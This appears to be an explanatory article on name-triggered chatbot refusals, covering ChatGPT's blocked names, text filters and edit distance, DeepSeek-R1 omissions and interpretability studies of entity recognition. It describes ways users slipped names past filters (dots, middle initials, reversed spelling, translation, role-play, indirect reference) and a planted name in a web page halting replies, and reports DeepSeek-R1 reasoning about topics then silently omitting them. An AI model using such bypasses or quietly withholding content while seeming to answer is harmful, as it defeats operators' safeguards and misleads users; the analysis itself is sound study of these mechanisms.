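# Do Language Model Refusals About Named People Survive Misspelling, Translation and Indirect Reference?

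## What a name-triggered refusal is

A name-triggered refusal is any refusal, error or canned reply that an AI chatbot gives because a particular person's name is in the request or in the answer. It can happen even when the question is as plain as "Tell me about this person." Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists the best-known examples, a few names that made OpenAI's ChatGPT break off its replies.

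Companies block names because language models sometimes invent damaging claims about real people, who then threaten to sue or file privacy requests. In 2023 ChatGPT told users that the Australian mayor Brian Hood had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the claim. According to Ars Technica, the company agreed to filter out the false statements, and a Taiwanese review of such disputes, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), notes that Hood never sued. The radio host Mark Walters did sue OpenAI, and lost in 2025, but in July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. People can also use privacy law. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, they can ask the company to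 keep inaccurate or excessive information about them out of ChatGPT's answers, and the company weighs each request against free expression and the public interest. In one data-protection dispute, The Decoder reported, OpenAI maintained that it could block requests containing a name but could not correct the data without side effects.

In an invented case similar to Hood's, Ilse Varga is mayor of Norhaven, where she exposed a bribery scheme. A chatbot keeps telling people that she took the bribes. She complains, and the company behind the chatbot decides to stop it from answering questions about her. The company can put the block in several places, and its choice greatly affects what happens when somebody misspells her name.

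### From the question to the displayed answer

A language model computes what text is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are short units of text. A common word is often one token, while a rare surname may take several. The model passes the tokens through a series of layers, or stages of computation, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. After the last layer, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Whatever the model has learned about Ilse Varga is stored in the numbers set during training, not in a separate entry that could be deleted, and it affects the answer only through the activations.

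A chatbot wraps this model in ordinary software. When a user asks about the mayor, the software may check the request before the model receives it. The operator usually also adds a system prompt before the user's words. It contains standing instructions that the user does not normally see, which could tell the model not to discuss the mayor. The model then writes its answer token by token. More software may check the answer during or after writing, and the text stays on the screen only if it passes.

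The simplest check is a text filter, software outside the model that searches a request or answer for listed words and stops the reply if it finds a match. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can list up to 10,000 words or phrases of at most three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches in prompts, responses or both. The customer also writes the message users see after a block. A two-word name like "Ilse Varga" could be listed, and everyone who typed it would see the same message.

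Such a filter does not change the model behind it. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters around the Gemini models as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When one of them blocks a response, it clears the text and gives the model no feedback. So if the company's only measure is a text filter, the model is still as likely to generate the false story about the mayor as it was before she complained. Many outside checks use classifiers instead of word lists. These are separate models that judge whether a text breaks a policy, so they can flag a sentence that contains none of the listed words.

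The company could instead change the model. A trained refusal is one that the model writes itself, because developers trained it on certain kinds of requests paired with replies that decline them, or rewarded it for declining. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain facts, such as those about one person. A model with a trained refusal might reply that it cannot discuss Ilse Varga. After successful unlearning, it should have nothing to report about her and should answer much as it would about any obscure official.

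Developers can combine these measures. The *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them using safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. This makes it hard to tell which safeguard produced a given refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to Anthropic's model Opus 5 and counted 794 stops by a classifier outside the model and 790 refusals written by the model itself. The classifier stopped none for Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5. The prompts were harmful, controversial or merely harmful-sounding, and the counts might be quite different for prompts that name people, but the same ambiguity would arise.

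### Errors, canned replies and generated refusals

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's filters, so they have to infer the source of a refusal from its form. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful scheme for this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They prompted 14 models with "Tell me about [Person X]" for 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported, and sorted the refusals into three types.

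An error refusal is a moderation error that the application returns in place of any reply, and it shows up in the logs. A canned refusal is a preset denial. A refusal counts as canned once exactly the same wording has come back to different questions a fixed number of times. All other refusals are generated refusals, which are harder to detect because their wording varies. To find them, Noels and colleagues gave a second language model the person's Wikipedia page and had it label each answer as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. They did not count mismatches as refusals because they reasoned that a company is unlikely to steer its model into inventing things.

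Noels and colleagues take errors and canned replies as signs that the request or the answer triggered a moderation rule, typically in software around the model. They attribute generated refusals to the model's own training. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, a generated refusal may appear on one attempt and not on the next.

This is a reasonable guide to where the block sits, but it is not proof. A model can learn one stock sentence in training and repeat it word for word, and the reply will then be counted as canned. A line in the system prompt produces the opposite error, because the model words the refusal itself although nobody trained it to refuse questions about that person. Randomness is not conclusive either, because a text filter that checks only answers will seem erratic if some answers spell out the name and others say "the mayor".

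Developers who reach a model through its API, the interface for other programs, get better evidence. Anthropic documents three kinds of API refusal, similar to the scheme of Noels and colleagues: a classifier stops the reply and leaves a marker, a failed validation check returns an error code, or the model declines in ordinary text. A Google Cloud reference page lists separate stop codes for a term on a configured blocklist and for sensitive personal information. People using a chat window don't see these codes. However, an API can lack a block that the consumer product has, as happened with the ChatGPT names.

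Generated refusals about people are also hard to interpret because the model may simply lack information. Noels and colleagues read the replies and found that some "refusals" were statements that the model did not know the politician. If a chatbot says it has no information about Ilse Varga, the reason could be ignorance, successful unlearning, or a trained refusal worded as a lack of knowledge.

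A model's internal activations do not cleanly separate refusals due to missing knowledge from refusals for safety. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of closely matched questions, many from templates such as a request for somebody's phone number. In one version the subject was fictional or otherwise impossible to answer about, and in another it was real but sensitive; each had a harmless control. Both kinds of refusal shifted the activations in largely the same direction relative to the controls, and the differences between them emerged mainly in the later layers.

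### Leaks and over-blocking

A name-triggered refusal can fail in two ways. A leak is an answer about a protected person that the refusal should have stopped, such as a reply that repeats the bribery story about the mayor because the user typed "Ilsa" instead of "Ilse". Over-blocking is the refusal of harmless requests, including those about other people with the same name. Suppose a swimming teacher in another town is also called Ilse Varga and wants help with her CV. A filter that matches text would block her request because her name is identical to the mayor's.

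Why does reducing one failure tend to increase the other? Suppose the system gives every request a score *s* for how strongly it seems to concern the mayor, and refuses whenever *s* is at or above a threshold *t*. Then

leak rate = P(*s* < *t*, given that the request is about the mayor)

over-blocking rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given that the request is harmless).

As *t* falls, the leak rate falls or stays the same, and the over-blocking rate rises or stays the same. Google Cloud lets customers adjust this kind of threshold for categories such as harassment, with settings from "Block few" to "Block most". A text filter has no score, but adding entries to its list has the same effect. If the company adds the surname "Varga" alone, the filter catches "Ilse Varga" however "Ilse" is misspelled, but it also catches everyone else named Varga.

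Measurements of the trade-off come from work on harmful requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Two existing defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, they raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points over the undefended model. Testing only on ordinary questions would have missed almost all of this increase. The equivalent of XSTest for names would be a set of questions about namesakes. A company that tested its block only on unrelated questions, such as recipes and algebra, would learn very little about over-blocking.

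This trade-off comes from moving the threshold within a single system, so a system with few leaks need not over-block. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across them, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, these rates were 0.80% and 0.16% respectively for Qwen-2.5-7B, but 40.70% and 11.70% for Airavata-7B. In terms of the formula, models differ in how well their scores separate the two groups of requests as well as in where the threshold lies, and better separation lowers both error rates. For a person's name, better separation would require a system that can tell the mayor from the swimming teacher, which a list of words cannot do.

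### Six ways of asking about Ilse Varga

A user who wants to know about the mayor and the bribes can ask in at least these ways:

1. With the exact name: "Who is Ilse Varga?"
2. With a misspelling: "Who is Ilsa Vargha?"
3. In another script, for example in Russian, where her name becomes Ильзе Варга.
4. With a description: "Who is the mayor of Norhaven, the one in the bribery case?" This is an indirect reference, which picks out a person by office, deeds or relations without using the name.
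5. Through role-play: the user asks for a scene in which a reporter interviews Ilse Varga about the bribes.
6. Over several turns: the user asks about Norhaven, then about its town hall, then about who runs it, and finally what "she" did.

A text filter on requests would treat the role-play much like the plain question, because both contain the exact name, but it would find nothing to match in the description. A filter on answers might still act when the request uses the description, since a helpful reply would probably contain the words "Ilse Varga". A trained refusal depends on whether the model connects the wording with the person, and then on whether that connection still triggers the refusal in an unfamiliar setting. No published study appears to have tested a single name-triggered refusal on all six.

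### Evidence about people and evidence about harmful requests

Much of what researchers know about refusals concerns requests for dangerous or abusive material, and definitions of refusal tend to reflect this. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses that decline a request to maintain safety and ethical standards, which would exclude a response that declines because the model has no information about a mayor. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts every time a model declines to answer, for any reason, and this broader definition suits refusals about named people better.

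Of the work above, only the press reports and the study by Noels and colleagues directly address refusals about named people. That study covers political figures, whom a company may avoid for reasons unrelated to a complaint. Jordan, *Beyond the Prompt*, and Al Hasan and Biswas all measured refusals of harmful or harmful-sounding requests. Son and colleagues fall in between because access to personal data is one of their 20 topics, alongside others such as cybersecurity abuse.

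The difference matters because the harm in a harmful request is part of its meaning. A request for bomb-making instructions is still about a bomb after translation or paraphrase, and training on thousands of dangerous requests gives a model a chance to learn what they have in common. "Who is Ilse Varga?" contains nothing dangerous. The only ground for refusing is who she is, so the model has to recognise her before it can refuse on that ground. Findings about how a refusal arises inside a model may well apply to both kinds, since the same network produces both. Success rates are much less transferable, because a model that still refuses the bomb question in Russian may not recognise Ильзе Варга as the mayor of Norhaven.

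## Filters that match the name as text

The best-documented name-triggered refusals come from ChatGPT, and the first followed a complaint by Brian Hood. Members of the public had told Hood that ChatGPT was naming him among the guilty in a 1999 to 2004 bribery case involving his former employer, Note Printing Australia, a company owned by Australia's central bank (Fortune, 2023). About a month after he threatened to sue, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT failed on the words "Brian Hood", according to the site's article *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

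This got little attention until late 2024, when users found that "David Mayer" had the same effect. They soon found that the same was true of Jonathan Turley, a law professor in Washington; Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies the internet; David Faber, a CNBC television anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection lawyer. In tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing the name of Mayer, Turley or Zittrain anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat.

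OpenAI lifted the Mayer block within days. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy and, in a separate statement, that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. OpenAI did not call the other blocks mistakes. When The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* appeared, the chatbot could write "David Mayer" again, but the other five names still caused the error.

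### What outsiders know about the reasons

Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected to the headline of Benj Edwards's Ars Technica article, which claimed to "know why" ChatGPT blocked these names. Masnick argued that the article offered much the same speculation as everyone else's. Edwards replied in the comments under Techdirt's article that the names were on a hard-coded filter dating from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, and that the filter was meant to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people. He added that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed this.

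A company's silence is weak evidence, but OpenAI's second statement supports Edwards's claim about the filter by confirming that the company has a tool that flags names. The reasons for blocking individual names are much less certain. ChatGPT had invented a story about Turley. According to his *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), the story included a sexual harassment claim that nobody had made, a trip that never took place, and a Washington Post article that did not exist. Scorza had explained online how to use European data-protection law to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted. Nobody has found anything similar for Faber. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reported that Zittrain had not asked for a block and did not know why there was one.

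A legal dispute with OpenAI does not explain the list either. Turley told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that the company had never contacted him. The site also tested whether names were blocked because the New York Times had cited those people's work in its copyright complaint against OpenAI, which cited both Turley and Zittrain. ChatGPT gave no error when 404 Media entered the names of other Times writers whose work the complaint cited.

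At least one block was still in place in April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" and repeatedly got the familiar error. The group read this as political bias because ChatGPT answered a question about one of his opponents, but a comparison with one other person cannot establish that. Nobody appears to have published a dated test from 2026, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still blocks any of the five names. Undated or second-hand reports are a poor substitute because they can be out of date. For example, Turley's column of 16 December 2024 still listed Mayer as blocked about two weeks after reporters had found that the name worked.

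### How a text filter works

A text filter puts the text into a standard form, compares it with a list, and stops the reply if there is a match. Suppose the company in the invented case puts "Ilse Varga" on such a list.

The filter first normalises the text by removing differences that should not matter. It might convert capitals to lowercase, reduce several spaces to one, strip accents and drop punctuation. "ILSE   VARGA" and "Ilse Varga" then both become "ilse varga".

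The filter then searches the normalised text for each entry on the list. Programmers often write the entries as regular expressions (regexes), which are patterns that can match several strings. For example, a regex can match "ilse", then any amount of blank space, then "varga". The filter also needs a rule about where words begin and end. Without one, an entry for "Ann Lee" would match a request about Joann Leeds, because her normalised name contains "ann lee".

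If the filter finds a match, the surrounding software discards the reply and shows a fixed message. This is harder when users see the answer while the model is still writing it. The model may produce "Ilse" and "Varga" as separate tokens, and "Ilse" alone is not on the list, so the software must either hold back the last few words until it has checked them or be able to delete text already on the screen.

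How a filter normalises text before matching determines how small a change gets a name past it. Sewell (2024), in *Solved*, reported that ChatGPT would print a blocked name if it had a dot in it, or a middle name or initial between the first and last names. Sewell, writing for the software company Builder.io, concluded that OpenAI was using strict regexes. He inferred this from outside the company and did not describe his tests in any detail, but the inference is sensible, because a dot would have made no difference if the filter had removed punctuation before comparing. He also defended the method, saying that Builder.io's own product uses a similar list and that adding a line to it is much faster and cheaper than retraining a model to avoid a handful of names.

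### Where the ChatGPT filter sat

Several observations indicate that ChatGPT's block was in software that checked the answer, not in the model itself. The consumer apps gave the error, but the API was unaffected, according to coverage of Ars Technica's article. If OpenAI had trained its models to refuse questions about these people, or to unlearn information about them, developers would probably have met the same refusals through the API. This is not conclusive, because the apps and the API may not always run the same version of a model.

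A test with backwards spelling shows that the filter checked ChatGPT's answers. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT still failed when users asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That request does not contain "David Mayer", so a filter that only searched requests would have let it through. But the model had to write the name to answer, and a filter on the answer would find it.

This explanation fits the Wall Street Journal's description of the error, in which the chatbot stopped partway through its answer and deleted the text it had already shown. An answer filter can also explain why ordinary questions led to errors, because a reply to "Who is David Mayer?" will nearly always repeat the name. OpenAI may also have checked requests, which the published tests cannot rule out. The speed of the repair also fits a filter, since removing an entry from a list takes minutes.

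ChatGPT's own explanations for being unable to write Mayer's name are not useful evidence. It told The New York Times, Deccan Herald's source, that it was not sure what had happened, and it gave The Independent a list of possible causes, including privacy concerns and incomplete data. The model normally gets no feedback from a filter that runs after it, so it could only generate a plausible answer.

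All this evidence concerns refusals about named people, but it is informal. Reporters and users each tried a few prompts, mostly within the same two weeks, and did not count how often each variation worked.

### What an answer filter catches and misses

A filter on the answer checks what the model writes, so it can block an answer even if the user never types the name. One user discovered this by asking ChatGPT about Akhmed Chatayev, a Chechen militant who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. ChatGPT discussed Chatayev and used his real name repeatedly. When the user asked about his aliases, it gave one, "Akhmed Shishani", and began a sentence about another. The text got as far as "David" before the error appeared.

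That request contained nothing on the list and was about somebody else, but the filter stopped the reply because it would have contained the blocked name. Checking replies in this way also gives Ilse Varga some protection against questions that describe her without naming her, although the filter has no information about who holds which office.

The filter gives no protection if the reply leaves the name out. Suppose the model answers, "The mayor took payments from a building firm and later resigned." This is the kind of false story that the real mayor complained about, but it contains no name for the filter to match. A user might get such an answer by chance, or by asking for one that uses only job titles. The leak rate of an answer filter on questions about a person is therefore the share of answers about her that do not contain her name in a listed form. This rate will depend on the wording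 of the question and on how the model tends to phrase its answers, and the company cannot reduce it to zero by adding more spellings.

The filter can just as easily block too much. It cannot check whether a sentence is true, so an entry for "Brian Hood" blocks the true statement that he exposed the bribery as well as the false one that he took part in it. Turley complained that OpenAI had dealt with the false story about him by removing him altogether.

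A text filter also treats two names for one person as unrelated. Many people online guessed that the Mayer block protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. The Wall Street Journal thought this unlikely, partly because ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". That is weak evidence, because a filter for "David Mayer" would let "David de Rothschild" through no matter whom OpenAI had in mind. Rothschild's statement that he had made no removal request is better evidence against the guess.

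Because the filter reacts to any appearance of the name, third parties can trigger it too. Somebody could hide a blocked name in a web page or document. If a user then asked the chatbot to summarise the page and the summary repeated the name, the filter would stop the reply. The attack would fail if the summary left the name out. Shibu (2024) reported that some experts saw a possible security weakness in the blocked names. One such interruption would do little damage, but it could be a nuisance because users had to open a new window to carry on, as Tangermann noted in *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name “David Mayer”*.

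### Allowing for misspellings

A company that worries about misspellings can have the filter accept near matches. The usual measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A filter with tolerance *k* blocks a word *w* when its distance from a listed word *m* is at most *k*:

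*d*(*w*, *m*) ≤ *k*

Exact matching is the case *k* = 0.

A computer finds the distance by working through the beginnings of the two words. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* letters of one and the first *j* letters of the other. If one of these beginnings is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise,

*D*(*i*, *j*) = min{ *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c* },

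where *c* is 0 if the two latest letters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one.

For "Mayer", the results look like this:

| Surname in the text | Change from "Mayer" | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer | *a* becomes *e* | 1 |
| Maier | *y* becomes *i* | 1 |
| Mayr | *e* disappears | 1 |
| Maher | *y* becomes *h* | 1 |
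| Mayor | *e* becomes *o* | 1 |
| Meier | *a* becomes *e*, *y* becomes *i* | 2 |
| Baker | *m* becomes *b*, *y* becomes *k* | 2 |

With a tolerance of one change, the filter catches a user who types "David Meyer" or "David Maier" while looking for David Mayer. It also blocks everyone whose real name is David Meyer or David Maier, as well as anyone named David Maher, which is clearly a different name. If the filter ignores capitals and punctuation, it also blocks the sentence "We met David, mayor of Norhaven". Raising the tolerance to two catches the spelling "Meier" but also blocks anyone named David Baker.

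The number of accepted strings grows quickly. With the 26 letters of the English alphabet, "mayer" has 281 neighbours: 125 by substitution, 5 by deletion and 151 by insertion. "David" also has 281. If the filter tolerates one change in each word, it accepts 282 × 282 = 79,524 versions of the full name, counting the correct spellings. Most of these are nonsense that nobody will ever type, so the harm depends on how many are real people's names. Short, common surnames such as Mayer tend to have many neighbours that are also real names. A filter could tolerate an error or two in a long, unusual name with little over-blocking.

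"Ilsa Vargha" is one change away from the mayor's name in each word, so this filter would catch it. It would miss the Russian spelling, "Ильзе Варга", because Cyrillic letters are different characters from Latin ones even when they look alike. Turning "Varga" into "Варга" takes five substitutions, one for each letter. To catch the Russian spelling, the company would have to convert Cyrillic to Latin letters during normalisation or list that spelling separately.

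OpenAI's filter does not seem to have blocked near matches. Sewell got names through by adding a dot, which a filter that allowed for any one inserted character would have caught. No published test appears to have tried "David Meyer" on ChatGPT while it was blocking "David Mayer".

### Other people with the same name

Even a filter that matches only the exact spelling of a name blocks namesakes. While it lasted, the Mayer block affected every David Mayer, including any who wanted help with a letter he would sign with his own name. Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor of human-centred computing, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs a way to make shared names unique, since there are lots of David Mayers.

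One of them had already suffered much worse from name matching. David Mayer was a theatre historian in Manchester whose name was on a terrorist watch list because Chatayev had used it as an alias. According to Deccan Herald, the historian's family described thwarted travel plans, frozen financial transactions and blocked academic correspondence, and the problems continued until he died in 2023, aged 94. Some people later guessed that ChatGPT blocked the name because of him, but OpenAI would not discuss it. The watch list and the ChatGPT filter both apparently treated the text of a name as if it identified one man.

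A trained detector can use context as well as spelling. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that finds personal details in text so that other software can remove them. The model has no list of names. It uses each token and up to 128 tokens on either side to estimate whether the token begins, continues or ends a private person's name, belongs to another category such as a phone number, or is ordinary text. A decoder then selects the most plausible consistent sequence of labels. Users can tune the decoder to remove more text or to make fewer unnecessary removals.

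Such a detector could well recognise "Ilsa Vargha" as a name from the sentence around it. But De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, that it may do worse on non-Latin scripts, and that it sometimes removes the names of public entities. It also doesn't identify which person a name refers to. It would flag the swimming teacher Ilse Varga as readily as anyone else, and might not flag the mayor because she is a public figure. To block only the mayor, a company would still have to compare the detected names with a list, and so decide again how much difference in spelling to tolerate. The model card does not connect this detector with ChatGPT's blocked names.

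### Errors and omissions in DeepSeek

ChatGPT's name blocks were easy to notice, but an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 found that visible blocks may be only a small part of what a system withholds. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask the model, in Chinese, to comment on each topic. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare that reasoning with its answers.

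The model gave neither reasoning nor an answer on twelve topics, or 1.9%. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of these and an empty reply for the other eight. On another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred in a comparison set of 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

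The four error messages probably came from software that rejected the request before the model had written anything. In ChatGPT, by contrast, the app stopped replies that had already started, and the API did not have the block. The eight empty replies could have several causes. In the other 72 cases, the model had plainly processed the topic but gave an answer that avoided it. That looks more like the effect of training than of a word list, but Qiu and colleagues point out that it is unclear from DeepSeek's documentation whether a filter or some other step comes between the reasoning and the answer.

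Like text filters, the measure Qiu and colleagues used can also miss paraphrases. For each topic, they divided the number of topic words in the answer by the number in the reasoning and counted a score of zero as an omission, so an answer that discussed the topic entirely in other words would count as an omission too. They describe the answers in this group as off-topic, so paraphrase is unlikely to account for most of them, but it could have inflated the count.

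The audit covered political topics rather than people and used one wording for each, so its percentages cannot be applied to refusals triggered by names. But omissions outnumbered hard blocks by six to one, which is a reason to read the answers as well as count the errors. A tester who recorded only error messages would wrongly conclude that a block on Ilse Varga had failed if the model reasoned about the mayor and then wrote three paragraphs about Norhaven's town hall instead.

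## How a model recognises a name and declines to answer

Unlike a text filter, a trained refusal depends on what the model computes from the name. Early researchers could study this computation only through the model's inputs and outputs. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, fitted a simple statistical model that predicted from the words in a question whether ChatGPT would refuse it. Across 10,000 questions from Quora, "trump" was among the strongest predictors of a refusal, along with words such as "muslims" and "stupid". But they noted that they could not tell whether ChatGPT avoided controversial people or whether such people attract questions that it would refuse anyway. Later researchers have looked for the causes of refusals in the models' activations.

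### How a name becomes a person

Suppose a model splits "Ilse Varga" into the tokens "Il", "se", "Var" and "ga". None of these identifies the mayor on its own, so the model has to combine them using attention, the part of each layer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention consists of many units, called heads, which work in parallel.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced this process in Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models from Google. They saved an activation from a run on a prompt about a subject the model knew, and inserted it into a run on a prompt about an unknown subject. If the prediction moved towards the known subject's answer, the activation carried relevant information. They found that early attention heads merge the name into its last token, and later heads extract facts from that token and move them to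 the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer.

Much of what a model has computed about a person sits in the activation at the last token of the name. An experiment with alternative names supports this. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested Gemma 2 on 500 pairs of questions, one using a subject's common name and the other a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common names. They then kept the rare name in the question but copied in the whole activation from the last token of the common name. This raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the entire difference. The model had the facts, but the rare name did not produce the activation that lets the model retrieve them.

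### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a part of this activation that indicates whether the model has any facts about the name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *a* measures how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. For any one token, most of the *a* values are zero. Researchers call each item in the dictionary a feature.

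To find the right features, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature they computed a separation score:

*s* = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

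They did this separately for each of the four types of subject, then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so that it worked for all of them. They reversed the subtraction to find a matching feature for known names. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature.

They then tested whether these features affect refusals by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs:

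*x*(new) = *x* + *αd*

Adding the unknown-name direction to the smallest Gemma 2 model raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of subject, on 100 questions about unknown subjects. It also made the model decline to give the birthplace of the basketball star LeBron James. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. When asked about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, the model gave a date of birth. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

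Steering towards "unknown" also made later attention heads attend less to the name, which would leave the model with fewer facts to answer from. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot. They therefore suggest that chat training reuses an existing signal of familiarity to control when the model declines.

### A refusal that recognition switches off

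In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million features, and used it to map which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt. The map is only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it by changing the features in Haiku itself.

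When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The map showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated a group of "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

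Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name seemingly random sports, including chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. Most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal values. Lindsey and colleagues studied individual prompts and did not report how often each outcome occurs. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

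An example from Lindsey and colleagues may explain false claims about people who are only slightly known. When they asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model lacked the fact it needed. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The false story about Ilse Varga could arise the same way, if her name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal but the model has few reliable facts about her.

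### What the 2026 replications found

The basic steering effect has held up, but it is less clear that models normally rely on these particular features. Che and Li repeated Ferrando and colleagues' experiment on 400 questions about unknown subjects, and steering raised the share of them that Gemma 2 declined from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Setting it to the extreme value reached in the original steering raised them by 12 points.

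Che and Li also swapped the feature's values between matched questions about known and unknown subjects. Giving the known subject the unknown subject's value reproduced only about 12% of the difference in refusals. So although researchers can change the model's decision by manipulating the feature, the decision usually seems to depend mostly on something else. Recognition could still drive the decision through many parts of the activation at once. Che and Li also tested a broader familiarity direction, computed by averaging activations, with mixed results. In Llama, inserting the direction's natural value reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, inserting it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%.

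Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, along a familiarity direction of this kind. The questions were about Polish athletes, with 42 each in well-known, obscure and invented groups. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" reduced refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies instead. Equally strong pushes in random directions produced no refusals and often gibberish. Like the original experiment, this shows that a strong push can control refusals, but not that the model normally decides whether to refuse by the same mechanism.

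A model can recognise names without having a refusal policy. Brzezinka also tested the largest models from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3. Their activations distinguished real names from invented ones, but none of these models refused in 1,600 answers. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on profession, but only 3% when asked about cities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar split between models that decline more often for less recognised people and models that always write a confident biography.

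In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues report a result that conflicts with Brzezinka's. In a small Gemma 2 model, a simple classifier separated real from fake subjects perfectly, but adding the average difference between their activations reduced refusals when it should have increased them. The study used a different model and different layers from Brzezinka's, and its questions were mostly about places and facts, such as the capital of the invented country Norlandia, so it is hard to know which difference explains the conflict. In both studies, the direction that best indicates familiarity is distinct from the one that produces a refusal.

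### Training a refusal for listed people

All of these experiments concern refusals due to missing knowledge. A company that wants to protect Ilse Varga needs a model to decline even though it recognises her. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this for a list of real people.

The dataset covers 2,492 people from Wikipedia, with 20 questions and answers about each written by GPT-4. The experiment used the 466 people about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. One tenth of them were the people to protect, and the model was supposed to keep answering questions about the rest. Half of the questions about each person were used for training and half for testing.

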